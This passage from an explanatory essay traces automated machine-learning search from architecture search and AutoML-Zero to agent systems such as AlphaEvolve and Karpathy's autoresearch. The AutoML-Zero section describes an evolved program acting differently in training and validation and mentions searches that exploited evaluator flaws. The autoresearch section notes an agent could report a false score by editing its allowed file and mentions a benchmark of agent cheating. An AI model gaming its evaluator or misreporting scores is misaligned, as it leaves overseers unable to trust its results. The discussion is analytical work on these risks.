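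*Parameter-Efficient Deep Learning for Ultrasound-Based Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) found a similar advantage while tuning a narrow model that reads ultrasound signals. With 500 trials each, TPE beat random search by 3 percentage points. Both results support the idea that adaptive search finds better models, but neither searcher used any knowledge of what it was changing.

### Three ways to search for an architecture

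Early architecture searches took far more computation. *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used a small neural network, called the controller, to propose designs. For each layer, the controller chose a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters from short lists. A program then built the design and trained it on CIFAR-10. The controller's reward was the cube of the design's validation accuracy.

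The controller learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by reward. For a batch of *n* networks, it adjusted its weights θ in this direction:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_{1:t-1};\theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

Here *a*ₜ is the controller's choice at step *t*, *R*ₖ is the reward for network *k*, and *b* is a moving average of earlier accuracies. Suppose *b* is 0.73. A network with 92 percent accuracy has a reward of 0.78, so the controller becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to it. A network with 88 percent accuracy has a reward of 0.68, so the choices that led to it become less likely. The proposer stores the controller's weights and the moving average.

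Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time on 800 GPUs, and 12,800 in total. The controller's best design had a test error of 4.47 percent. After they added 40 filters to each layer, the error fell to 3.65 percent, slightly below the 3.74 percent of a comparable hand-designed network.

White and colleagues report that the search took two weeks, which would be 11,200 GPU-days, but *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) gives 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days (printed as GPU-hours). The 2017 project reduced the compute to 2,000 GPU-days by using faster GPUs and searching only for a cell to repeat throughout the network.

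Evolution is a simpler way to search the same kind of space. The searcher keeps a population of scored designs. It draws a few at random, copies the best one with one small change, trains the copy and adds it to the population. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) introduced a version that removes the oldest design at each step instead of the worst. A design with a lucky score therefore cannot stay forever, and its features survive only if its descendants also score well. In a controlled comparison, evolution was somewhat faster than reinforcement learning and produced models of the same final quality.

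Both methods treat training as a black box. *DARTS* (2018), short for differentiable architecture search, uses the mathematics of training instead. It replaces the choice between operations on a connection with a weighted mixture of all of them:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\; o(x)$$

Each α is a number that the searcher can adjust smoothly. If there are five operations and one α is 1 while the others are 0, the operation with the α of 1 makes up about 40 percent of the mixture and each of the others makes up about 15 percent. Because the validation loss changes smoothly with the αs, the searcher can calculate which way to move them.

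DARTS alternates between adjusting the network's weights on training data and adjusting the αs on validation data. In principle, it should finish training the weights before every change to the αs, but according to *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), it approximates this with a single training step. At the end, it keeps the operation with the largest share on each connection and drops the rest, but an operation with 40 percent of a mixture may do worse on its own. For Dong and Yang's six-connection cell, such a proposer would store 30 αs and one set of shared network weights.

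These methods greatly reduced the computation needed for architecture search. *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021) compares computing time and error on ImageNet, a large image benchmark. A controller-based search reached 26.0 percent error after 2,000 GPU-days, an evolutionary search reached 24.3 percent after 3,150 GPU-days, and DARTS reached 26.7 percent after four GPU-days. The 2021 method reached 24.5 percent after four hours on one GPU.

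By the mid-2020s these ideas were established techniques. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents the DARTS procedure of mixing the operations, alternating the two updates and keeping the operation with the largest weight. *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) analyzes how quickly expected improvement, an older tuning rule, approaches the best design when scores are noisy. In 2026, TPE and CMA-ES remain practical tools for tuning models, as the overnight task and the ultrasound model show.

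### How random search nearly caught up

Architecture search is a harder test for the claim that clever searchers matter. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search on the same search space as DARTS, with a similar amount of computation. To avoid training every design separately, they trained one set of shared weights, using a different random network for each small batch of data. They used those weights to score thousands of random networks and then trained the most promising ones from scratch.

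On CIFAR-10, random search had an average test error of 2.85 percent, compared with the published 2.76 percent for DARTS. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, it reached a perplexity of 55.5, compared with 55.7 for DARTS. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

The results varied between runs. A second random search on the text task reached only 56.5, and six runs on the image task averaged 2.92 percent. Li and Talwalkar also say they scored the random CIFAR-10 candidates on the test images, which may make random search look slightly better than it was. DARTS probably had a small advantage on images, and neither method was clearly ahead on text.

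Earlier papers had made random search look much weaker because they evaluated very few random networks. One evaluated a single network, and the DARTS comparison used 8 for text and 24 for images. Li and Talwalkar also tested a random search that stops unpromising training runs early, which let them evaluate more than 300 networks for text and 700 for images. This search reached a perplexity of 56.4 on text and an average error of 3.03 percent on images.

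Much of the credit here probably belongs to the people who chose the operations, decided how to stack the cells and developed the training procedure. The best of the 24 random networks in the DARTS comparison had an error of 3.29 percent, lower than the 3.65 percent that Zoph and Le reached after training 12,800 networks in a more primitive search space. Better training methods, which people also designed, account for some of that improvement. On the text task, a hand-designed network with a perplexity of 54.4 beat every searched design in the comparison.

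Zoph and Le had found that their controller clearly outperformed random search in their text experiments, where the space contained about 6 × 10¹⁶ designs. Random search also did badly in the overnight task, where more than half of its trials crashed. How much an adaptive proposer helps seems to depend on how many bad designs people have already removed from the space. When experts have removed most of them, a developer loses little by using a searcher that stores almost nothing.

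### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem in 1997 that limits what any black-box searcher can achieve on average. Take a finite set of designs and a finite set of possible scores, and consider every possible way of assigning scores to designs. If *A* and *B* are two searchers that never try the same design twice, then for any sequence of scores *d* after *n* trials:

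$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, n, A) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, n, B)$$

The sum runs over every assignment *f*. Averaged over all of them with equal weight, Bayesian optimization does no better than random search.

An example with three designs, each either good or bad, shows why. There are eight possible assignments of good and bad, and a searcher that tries any two designs finds at least one good design in six of them. Looking at the first score before choosing the second design doesn't help, because each remaining design is good in exactly half of the assignments that fit that score.

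In real tuning problems, a slightly different learning rate usually gives a slightly different loss. That makes them unlike a random draw from all possible assignments, most of which give similar designs unrelated scores. TPE could therefore beat random search on every tuning problem a developer will ever meet without contradicting the theorem. The advantage has to come from assumptions that fit those problems, such as a kernel's assumption that similar designs have similar scores. Snoek and colleagues rejected one popular kernel because it assumed unrealistically smooth curves.

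The theorem does not rule out a "general" optimizer that outperforms people on every problem that arises in practice, since those problems are a tiny, highly structured part of all possible ones. It also doesn't address whether such an optimizer would be safe. CMA-ES is general in the more modest sense that it can run on any problem with numerical settings and a score. It applies so widely because it needs very little information about the problem, and people supply the rest when they choose the settings and ranges. To reduce that human contribution, researchers have to widen the search space, as Real and colleagues did by starting from empty programs, but most designs in the wider space are useless.

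## What happens when the search covers whole learning algorithms?

When a search covers whole learning algorithms, working designs become extremely rare, but a simple evolutionary searcher can still find some. The fullest test is AutoML-Zero, in which Real and colleagues evolved programs from nothing. In an architecture search, people choose a neural network and a standard training procedure in advance, but AutoML-Zero left both choices to the search.

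### Three functions and a small memory

Every candidate in AutoML-Zero is a program with three functions, Setup, Predict and Learn, which share a small virtual memory. In the main experiments, the memory had room for 8 single numbers, 14 vectors and 3 matrices. A typical instruction reads from one or two addresses, applies an operation and writes the result to another address.

Real and colleagues allowed 65 operations, which they chose by imagining a school mathematics curriculum that stops just before calculus. The list includes addition, sines, matrix multiplication and random numbers, but no derivatives. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which uses derivatives to work out how to change each weight to reduce the error. A program in this search that learns by gradient descent must therefore contain its own instructions for computing derivatives.

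The evaluator clears the memory and runs Setup once. For each training example, it runs Predict on the features, then reveals the correct label and runs Learn. After training, it runs Predict alone on the validation examples and checks the answers. The memory persists throughout, so Learn can store weights there for Predict to use. A program's score is its median result over several tasks.

The search starts with empty programs and uses the evolutionary method described earlier for architectures. At each step, it removes the oldest program and copies the best of a random sample, which here contains ten programs. In nine cases out of ten, it makes one random change to the copy before scoring it.

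The change can add or delete an instruction, replace all the instructions in one function, or alter one argument, such as a constant or an address. The largest experiments ran 10,000 populations of 100 programs in parallel and sometimes exchanged programs between them. The proposer therefore stored about a million programs and their scores, but no information about what any instruction does.

### How rare is a working algorithm?

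To measure how rare good programs are, Real and colleagues generated random ones and counted those that outperformed a hand-designed reference. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, about 1 program in 10⁷ did. On other simple tasks, good programs were as rare as 1 in 10¹². These figures probably understate the difficulty, because for this measurement the researchers allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the length of each function.

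If only 1 in 10¹² programs succeeds, a random searcher needs about 3 × 10¹² trials for a 95 percent chance of finding one that does. AutoML-Zero could test up to 10,000 programs per second on one processor core, so the search would take about nine and a half years. If each trial took five minutes, as in Karpathy's overnight setup, it would take 28 million years. Searching such a sparse space is practical only when the evaluator is extremely fast.

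The speed came from human engineering. The researchers shrank the tasks, stopped weak candidates early, and ran each new program for 20 steps to check whether its predictions matched those of a program they had already scored. In a simplified version of the experiment, none of 30 searches using the basic method beat a plain neural network. About half did once the researchers added early stopping, the check for matching programs, exchanges between populations, and a second dataset. In a competition entry, the team reported a total of a trillion algorithms for a single experiment.

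Evolution was about five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and Real and colleagues report that it can be tens of thousands of times faster on harder tasks. Evolution can improve a program that is already slightly better than its rivals, whereas random search starts again each time. The choice of search method mattered much more here than in the expert-built space of DARTS, where random search nearly matched a more sophisticated method.

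### Copying the teacher's answers

To make sure a solution existed, Real and colleagues also generated tasks with "teacher" networks. A teacher is a two-layer neural network with random weights, and its outputs serve as the correct labels. The researchers then checked whether evolution could reconstruct the teacher's code.

When the evaluator used only one teacher, the search produced a program with the teacher's weights written into it as constants. The program scored well because it predicted well, but it learned nothing, and the researchers wanted a learning algorithm. With 100 different teachers, fixed constants no longer worked, and the search produced a program that learns its weights by backpropagation, the standard way of computing derivatives in a neural network.

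The same search therefore found either a memorized answer or a general method, depending on how many tasks the evaluator contained. Testing on held-out tasks would have exposed the memorized answer, because its constants would fail on a new teacher. The rediscovery of backpropagation is impressive, but the researchers made the search easier in this experiment by allowing only operations that appear in two-layer networks and fixing the number of instructions.

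### What evolved from pictures

The main experiments removed that help. Each task was to tell apart two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures, such as airplanes and frogs, after a random projection had reduced each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. The search used 36 of the 45 possible pairs of classes, and the other 9 were used to choose among its results.

The first successful programs were linear models with hard-coded weights. Gradient descent appeared later, with flaws that further mutations fixed. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on the held-out pairs.

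Real and colleagues tuned the constants of the best program and tested it on full-size pictures. It classified 84.06 percent correctly, compared with 82.22 percent for a two-layer network and 77.65 percent for a linear model, both tuned with as much computing as the evolved program had used in total. It also beat the two-layer network on three other image datasets, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. But the best architecture searches find networks that exceed 97 percent on the harder task of sorting all ten classes, because these searches start from convolutions and other parts that people invented.

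The search also adapted its programs to the conditions of the task. When training had to be short, all 30 runs produced a learning rate that shrinks over time, a technique engineers use for the same purpose, compared with only 3 of 30 runs when training was longer. With ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate from the average of the weights, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

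### Different weights in training and validation

The best program used one set of weights during training and another during validation. Alongside its current weights *W*ₜ, it kept a running sum of the weights from every training step:

$$W' = \sum_t W_t$$

The program replaced its current weights with this sum at the end of Predict and restored them at the start of Learn. During training the evaluator always calls Learn after Predict, so the replacement had no effect. It never calls Learn during validation, so from the second picture onwards Predict used the sum.

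Summing the weights was useful and harmless. For classification, it gives the same answers as averaging them, which is a well-known way to make a model more reliable. When Real and colleagues removed the summing and retuned the program, validation accuracy fell by 4.11 percent, the largest loss from removing any of the program's features.

None of the 65 operations indicates whether the program is in training or validation. The program behaved differently in the two because of the order in which the evaluator called the program's functions. Random edits produced this switch, and selection kept it because it raised the score; neither step depended on recognizing a test. The same process can preserve a harmful quirk, and other evolutionary searches have exploited flaws in their evaluators. The researchers found the switch by studying the code, since a high validation score could not have revealed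 it.

### The cost of reading evolved code

That study took considerable work. The raw programs contained many instructions that didn't affect the prediction, such as random vectors that nothing used. Software could delete these, but the team then had to guess which remaining parts mattered, remove them one at a time, retune the program and measure the loss. They also inserted promising parts into simpler programs to see whether those improved.

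Some programs failed on new data, and only a close reading of the code could explain why. Several used the length of a vector as the learning rate, which happened to work well on the small search tasks. On larger images the length changed, and accuracy could drop sharply. The researchers had to find each such line by hand and replace it with a tunable constant.

The search space also had limits that more computing could not remove. Programs processed one example at a time, so they could not express techniques that work on batches. They also had no loops, so a deep network would have had to evolve layer by layer. Nor could they express convolutions. In 2020 Real and colleagues wrote that they had not yet evolved a fundamentally new algorithm.

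### Lion: a narrower search with a useful result

The next well-known result came from a narrower search. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched only for an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. They supplied the network and its gradients, let candidate programs use 45 mathematical functions, and started the population from AdamW, the most widely used optimizer, instead of from empty programs.

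This space was still infinite, because programs could be any length. The best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW. The team tried allowing loops and conditional statements but left them out because they did not improve the results. The whole search took about 3,000 days of computing on a single TPU V2, an early version of Google's machine-learning chip.

Its most useful product was Lion. With *g* for the gradient, *m* for a running average of past gradients, η for the learning rate and λ for the weight decay, Lion makes two updates at each step:

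$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\bigl[\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g) + \lambda w\bigr], \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the change, so apart from weight decay, Lion moves a weight by the same amount whether its blended gradient is 0.003 or 30. Lion also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two.

People did part of this design work. The evolved program also contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and a clipping step, and Chen and colleagues removed all three after finding they made no difference to quality. The team had to choose among the search's results, because scores on the small search tasks did not reliably predict performance in full-scale training. In half of 50 runs, performance on a larger task started to decline early while the search score kept rising. The team therefore tested promising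 programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger and dropped those that failed to beat the baseline.

Lion raised one image model's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.48 to 77.44 percent, but another's by only about 0.1 points. In training large language models, the team saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and an existing optimizer. Google nevertheless uses Lion to train a production model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, describes Lion's short, readable rule as a strength but warns that optimizers found on small tasks need careful testing at larger scales.

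AutoML-Zero and Lion illustrate a trade-off that *OPTScientist* (2026) describes. Unrestricted code search is flexible but tends to produce invalid programs that are hard to audit, while a narrow search is easier to check but finds only variations on known methods.

### DiscoRL: a learned rule instead of a program

More recent work has produced a stronger learning rule that is harder to read. Oh and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind searched for a reinforcement-learning rule, which determines how an agent changes its behavior after receiving rewards. The rule they found, DiscoRL, is a neural network that takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets that the agent's own network moves toward.

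To find the rule, the team trained many agents in parallel, each in its own game. They then calculated how a small change in the rule's weights would have changed the agents' performance, and adjusted the weights accordingly. Like DARTS, this method relies on such calculations, so it is not strictly black-box search. One version, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games, and a later one, Disco103, came from 103 games. According to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores.

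Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing rules on several difficult benchmarks, including games not used in the search. Rules discovered using a larger and more varied set of games also performed better. Independent tests on small tasks have had more mixed results. When Gaspard trained small agents on six games, Disco103 beat DQN, a standard hand-designed method, on two and lost on four. These agents had far less training than those in the original work, so the results are weak evidence of how DiscoRL performs at full scale.

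In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) had to run experiments to find out how Disco103 uses its internal memory. On a simple ball-catching game, agents learned well even when Luo multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo repeatedly erased the rule's memory, agents no longer learned well with rewards below the normal size. A reader can see from Lion's formula that the size of the gradient hardly matters, but can't see anything comparable in DiscoRL's weights.

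### Is a large search space open-ended?

AutoML-Zero meets only half of the definition of an open-ended optimizer. Nobody listed its solutions in advance, and some surprised the researchers, but the researchers did fix the operations its programs could use. Every program could only do arithmetic on 25 memory addresses, and the evaluator stopped any program that ran more than four times as long as a plain neural network. The 65 operations allow an astronomical number of programs, but they still confine the search because no sequence of them opens a file or sends a message.

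Size alone therefore does not make a searcher open-ended in the sense that matters for safety. Lion's search space was infinite, but it contained only ways to update weights. A much smaller space could be more dangerous if it included a command that deletes files. The weight switch complicates this, because it depended on the evaluator's behavior as well as the listed operations. A developer who wants to know everything a program can do must also examine the code that runs it.

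Joar Skalse, as summarized in the Alignment Newsletter, distinguishes optimizers that solve a formally specified problem from optimizers that act on their environment to change it. This distinction helps to separate an optimizer's power from its danger. In the newsletter, Rohin Shah suggests that the difference is whether the optimizer has knowledge of its environment. He gives the example of a very powerful program for solving logic puzzles, which would look like the second kind if someone wrote the workings of the world into a puzzle and asked for actions that achieve a goal. A commenter replied that a brute-force solver with unlimited computing could solve even that puzzle without acting on the world to change it. AutoML-Zero's tasks contained only numbers and labels, so more computing would have given it better classifiers but no plans for acting on the world.

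Researchers in evolutionary computing often call a process "open-ended" if it keeps producing new problems as well as new solutions. Robert Lange of Sakana AI argues on Machine Learning Street Talk's *When AI Discovers The Next Transformer* (2026) that scientific progress requires such a process. Jeff Clune's proposal for "AI-generating algorithms" would automate the design of architectures, learning algorithms and training environments together. AutoML-Zero tried to automate the first two on a tiny scale, but people chose its tasks in advance.

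Gaspard made a small attempt at the third by training a DiscoRL-style rule on 16 games generated by random neural networks. The rule trained better agents than its untrained version did on all 26 test games, but fell short of DQN on most. Gaspard chose the training games once, before training began, so even here the process did not keep generating new problems.

Clune's full proposal carries a different risk from AutoML-Zero because it is meant to produce a general intelligence. The newsletter compares it to mesa-optimization, except that the developers want a powerful inner optimizer. A developer who wants an image classifier needs neither a general intelligence nor a powerful inner optimizer. Shah expected simulated environments to be too simple for the plan to work easily.

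Later program searches changed how candidates are proposed more than they changed the search space. *RecRSI* (2026) follows this work from AutoML-Zero, which combines mathematical operations, to FunSearch, in which a language model writes the candidate programs. Unlike random mutation, which uses no knowledge of the computer a program runs on, a language model was trained on a lot of text about computers.

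## How do language models change the search?

Language models let a search test far fewer programs and take far longer on each. AutoML-Zero depended on testing an enormous number of programs very quickly. A search that uses a language model, which has already learned how people write machine-learning code, can make progress with thousands of programs in total, even if each takes hours to test.

Systems also differ in how much freedom they give the language model. It may be limited to suggesting edits inside a fixed evolutionary program, or it may run the loop itself, editing a training script and launching experiments. With still more freedom, it may take on other research tasks, such as reading the literature, interpreting results and changing the data.

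### A language model in place of random mutation

Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023, which kept the evolutionary loop but replaced the random edit with a language model that read earlier programs and wrote a new one. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) compare FunSearch with its successor, *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. It drew millions of samples from a small model trained only on code, and using a larger model did not help.

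AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code in any programming language, and one evaluation can use about 100 hours of computing. Thousands of samples are enough, and stronger language models improve its results.

The user supplies a working program and a function that scores it. Comments in the program mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. A short controller program then repeats six steps:

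1. Draw a parent program from the archive, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. Ask a language model for edits to the parent.
4. Apply the edits.
5. Run the evaluator on the new program.
6. Store the program and its scores in the archive.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the steps with an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program with 79.6 percent accuracy, the current one with 86.2 percent, and an instruction to suggest an idea inspired by expert knowledge of machine learning. The language model's response describes the network as having only three residual blocks, a common building block in image networks, and recommends more capacity and regularization. Its edits raise the number of blocks to six and replace the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which adds weight decay. Each edit contains the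 exact lines to replace and their replacements, so simple code can apply it.

Random mutation could eventually produce the same program, but it would have to get several interdependent lines right by chance. Real and colleagues also had to specify the possible mutations in advance. AlphaEvolve doesn't need such a list because its language model draws on general knowledge of code to propose changes.

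The evaluator can work in stages, giving every new program a small, quick test and moving only the promising ones on to harder tests. A separate call to a language model can grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as simplicity. The archive is designed to keep a diverse set of programs as well as the highest-scoring ones, so that later prompts contain a variety of ideas.

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of their system mattered by removing them one at a time in a search for faster matrix multiplication. Results got worse when a small language model made all the proposals, when the prompt left out background on the problem, and when every prompt started from the same initial program. The gains therefore came from both the model's knowledge and the evolutionary search around it.

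| | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|
| Who controls the loop | A fixed controller program |
| What the proposer knows | General knowledge of code and machine learning, plus the programs, scores and background in the prompt |
| What it may execute | Nothing directly; it returns edits, and the evaluator runs the edited program |
| What it remembers | Nothing between calls; the archive stores programs and scores |
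| Who owns the evaluator | The user |

The language model doesn't execute anything directly, but the evaluator runs the code it writes. Unlike AutoML-Zero's programs, AlphaEvolve's are ordinary code, which can open files unless something stops it. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* advises customers to stop any program after 30 minutes at most and, before running programs, to reject those that contain certain risky commands. This check allows any command that isn't specifically forbidden. The search space is therefore much more open than AutoML-Zero's, even though a fixed program still controls the loop.

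### What AlphaEvolve changed at Google

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that also generated AlphaEvolve's edits. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, which the software divides into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the hardware. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better one.

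The evaluator measured running time on Google's TPU chips. Novikov and colleagues used half of the collected matrix shapes for the search and the rest to test the result. The new rule made this operation 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. These figures suggest the operation had taken roughly a twentieth of the training time. The work took days, compared with several months for engineers.

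Novikov and colleagues accurately describe this as Gemini optimizing its own training process, but the change was narrow. A tiling rule affects only how quickly the chip multiplies two matrices, so the search made Gemini faster to train without changing its design.

Other searches targeted Google's computing systems. One sped up FlashAttention, a core operation in language models, by 32 percent in a configuration that Google uses to run a model. Human experts confirmed that the new code was correct for every possible input. Another search produced a short formula for assigning jobs to machines, and the formula recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. The team preferred the formula to a trained neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it. A third search removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, although other design software had independently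 found the same simplification.

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, it also found better rules for managing a cache, a small store of frequently used data. Similar work had previously taken people months.

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes several customers who used it to improve narrow models. The retailer Coolblue cut the error of its 28-day demand forecast by more than 5 percent in about 200 iterations, using a score that combined accuracy over the first week and the full period and penalized forecasts that were too low. The payments company Klarna tested nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and doubled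 the training speed of one of its largest models. Google selected these success stories, so they show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

People still have to build the evaluator, which can take a lot of work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a larger model's internal activity. The paper reports a large overhead in building and refining the test environment. Because the scores were noisy, the evaluator had to train each design several times with different random seeds. An early design was fairly simple, but one from the end of the search had complicated gating and regularization.

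Google has also replaced the language model inside the system several times. Google Cloud lists Gemini 2.5 Flash as the default for experiments created before June 30, 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon for those created since October 26. Both models receive a prompt and return edits, while the customer's machine runs and scores the programs. An experiment can test at most 100,000 programs and last at most seven days, whichever model it uses. A developer can thus switch to a much more capable model without giving it more control over the loop.

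### An agent that edits the training script

AlphaEvolve's controller is a program that calls a language model. In Karpathy's autoresearch, the language model also does the controller's job and launches programs itself, following a loop that exists only as instructions in a text file. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) includes a version of these instructions, with the heading "LOOP FOREVER" and eleven steps that end with an instruction not to stop.

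*AutoScientists* (2026), in which a team of agents worked on Karpathy's task, reports an edit simple enough to follow through one cycle. The score is again in bits per byte, so lower is better.

1. **Read.** The agent reads the training script, the fixed evaluation file and the results so far. Running the original script gives a score of 0.99476.
2. **Form a hypothesis.** The script processes 524,288 tokens, or fragments of text, before each update to the network's weights. Training always lasts five minutes, so halving this batch should allow about twice as many updates.
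3. **Edit.** The agent changes the batch size from 2¹⁹ to 2¹⁸ tokens and saves the new version with Git, a program that tracks changes to code.
4. **Train.** It runs the script for five minutes and reads the new score, 0.98573, from the output.
5. **Keep or revert.** The score has improved, so the new version becomes the starting point for the next cycle. If it had got worse, the agent would have restored the old version. Either way, it adds a line to the results file.

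The *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* explains that the time limit is fixed, rather than the number of updates, because an edit can change the model's size or speed. The fixed limit favors whatever learns most in five minutes on that machine. According to the guide, if a run crashes because of a simple mistake, the agent fixes it and runs the script again, but if the idea is fundamentally bad, the agent records a crash and moves on. A classical tuner receives only a penalty score when a run crashes.

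A classical tuner's list of settings could have included batch size, but the agent can also make changes that nobody listed. In roughly the first 60 cycles of one run described in *Beneath the Diff* (2026), the agent adjusted the optimizer, swapped one type of normalization layer for another, and changed data handling and regularization. The variety did not last, so knowing many techniques does not ensure that an agent keeps trying them. Much of the paper concerns how such loops come to repeat the same kinds of edit.

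Karpathy also ran the agent for two days. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11 percent. Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML. He answered that the older architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison", because his system used a language model that could write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and access the internet. These are real differences in design, but they do not by themselves show that the resulting models are better.

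| | Autoresearch |
|---|---|
| Who controls the loop | The agent, following a person's written instructions |
| What the proposer knows | General knowledge, the full training script and past results; according to Karpathy, it also has internet access |
| What it may execute | Commands that edit the script, run it and save or restore versions |
| What it remembers | Saved versions of the code and a results file |
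| Who owns the evaluator | The person who set up the task, but the agent launches it |

The instructions restrict the agent to one file. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) repeats these rules for its own agents, which may not change the evaluation code or data or install new software. Because the rules are only written instructions, whether an agent could break them depends on its permissions on the computer.

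In Karpathy's autoresearch, the training script that the agent edits calls a scoring function in a fixed file and prints the result. The agent could therefore report a false score by editing only the file it is allowed to change, so the design relies on it to follow the purpose of the task as well as the rule about which file to edit. In AlphaEvolve, the fixed evaluator calls the code under design instead.

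Because the agent controls the loop, it can also choose when to test. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used a similar arrangement to study cheating. Its prompt encouraged the agent to alternate between edits and tests, but no program enforced that order. AlphaEvolve's proposer cannot choose when to test, because the controller evaluates every successfully edited program.

### Agents that run a wider research cycle

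A researcher also reads papers, works out why an experiment failed and decides what to study next. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) divides more of this work among language models. Each round has four stages: learn, design, experiment and analyze.

In the first stage, the system retrieves past experiments from its archive and related entries from a store of prior knowledge called the "cognition base". A component called the Researcher then writes a new program and a short explanation of the idea behind it. The Engineer runs the experiment using an evaluator the user specified. Finally, the Analyzer reads the full logs and writes a short report on what worked and why, which the system saves for later rounds.

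Xu and colleagues write the choice of the next program as:

$$p_t \sim P(p \mid S_t, R_t)$$

Here *p*ₜ is the program for round *t*, *S*ₜ is the sample of past experiments and *R*ₜ is the retrieved knowledge. In random mutation, the next program depends only on its parent and chance. In ASI-Evolve, it also depends on written lessons from earlier rounds, other people's research and what the language model learned in training.

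One task was to design a better attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. In a standard attention layer, computation grows with the square of the text's length. Xu and colleagues wanted designs whose computation grows more slowly, and used an existing design, DeltaNet, as the baseline. They filled the cognition base with about 150 entries from 100 papers. Extra agents checked each design for rule violations, repaired crashes and rejected near-duplicates.

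Over 1,773 rounds, the system generated 1,350 candidates. It first tested designs in models with about 20 million parameters, then retested promising ones at about 340 million. At the larger size, 105 designs beat DeltaNet. The researchers trained five of these at 1.3 billion parameters, and the best averaged 52.01 on the benchmarks, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a strong human-designed model.

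Most of that gain came on benchmarks that the search had used. The best design beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those but by only 0.25 points on six held-out benchmarks. One of the five designs had a lower overall average than Mamba2. The search found useful designs, but the held-out results support a much smaller improvement than the headline figure.

Xu and colleagues also attributed 51.7 percent of the ideas across all the designs to the cognition base and 38.2 percent to the system's own experience, and counted the other 10.1 percent as new. Among the 105 successful designs, the share from experience rose to 44.8 percent and the share of new ideas fell to 6.6 percent. By this count, the system succeeded mostly by combining and refining known ideas.

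The structure around the language model also made a difference. Xu and colleagues ran ASI-Evolve and two other evolutionary systems with the same model, Qwen3-32B, on the task of packing 26 circles into a square. Only ASI-Evolve reliably reached the best known level, and its results were in a similar range when they replaced Qwen3-32B with GPT-5-mini. On this small problem, ASI-Evolve's memory and analysis seem to have mattered more than the choice between those two models. On matrix multiplication, however, Novikov and colleagues found that a stronger model helped.

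Language models also do some of the evaluation in ASI-Evolve. In the attention task, a language model graded each design for complexity, efficiency and innovation, and this grade counted toward the design's score. In a second task, the system designed ways to clean training text, and the Analyzer scored 50 samples of cleaned text for each method. Language models therefore both proposed and judged the methods during the search. On ordinary benchmarks, used as a check at the end, models with 3 billion parameters averaged 44.13 after training on the cleaned text and 40.17 after training on the original.

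Although ASI-Evolve's language models fill all these roles, a fixed pipeline starts each round and sets the order of its stages. The models do more of the research than Karpathy's agent does, but they have less control over the loop.

### When the agent directs the whole project

In *Athanor* (2026), agents control a wide research cycle for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. One recorded turn begins twelve hours into a project, when a program it had set up to monitor the training log wakes the agent.

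The agent writes a short program to compare cut-off validation answers from before training with those from 25 steps in. It then reads the code of the training software. The problem is that training and validation choose tokens differently. Five of the six validation tasks always use the most likely next token, which tends to make the model repeat itself. During training, the model picks tokens with some randomness, which avoids the repetition but gives it no practice under those validation conditions.

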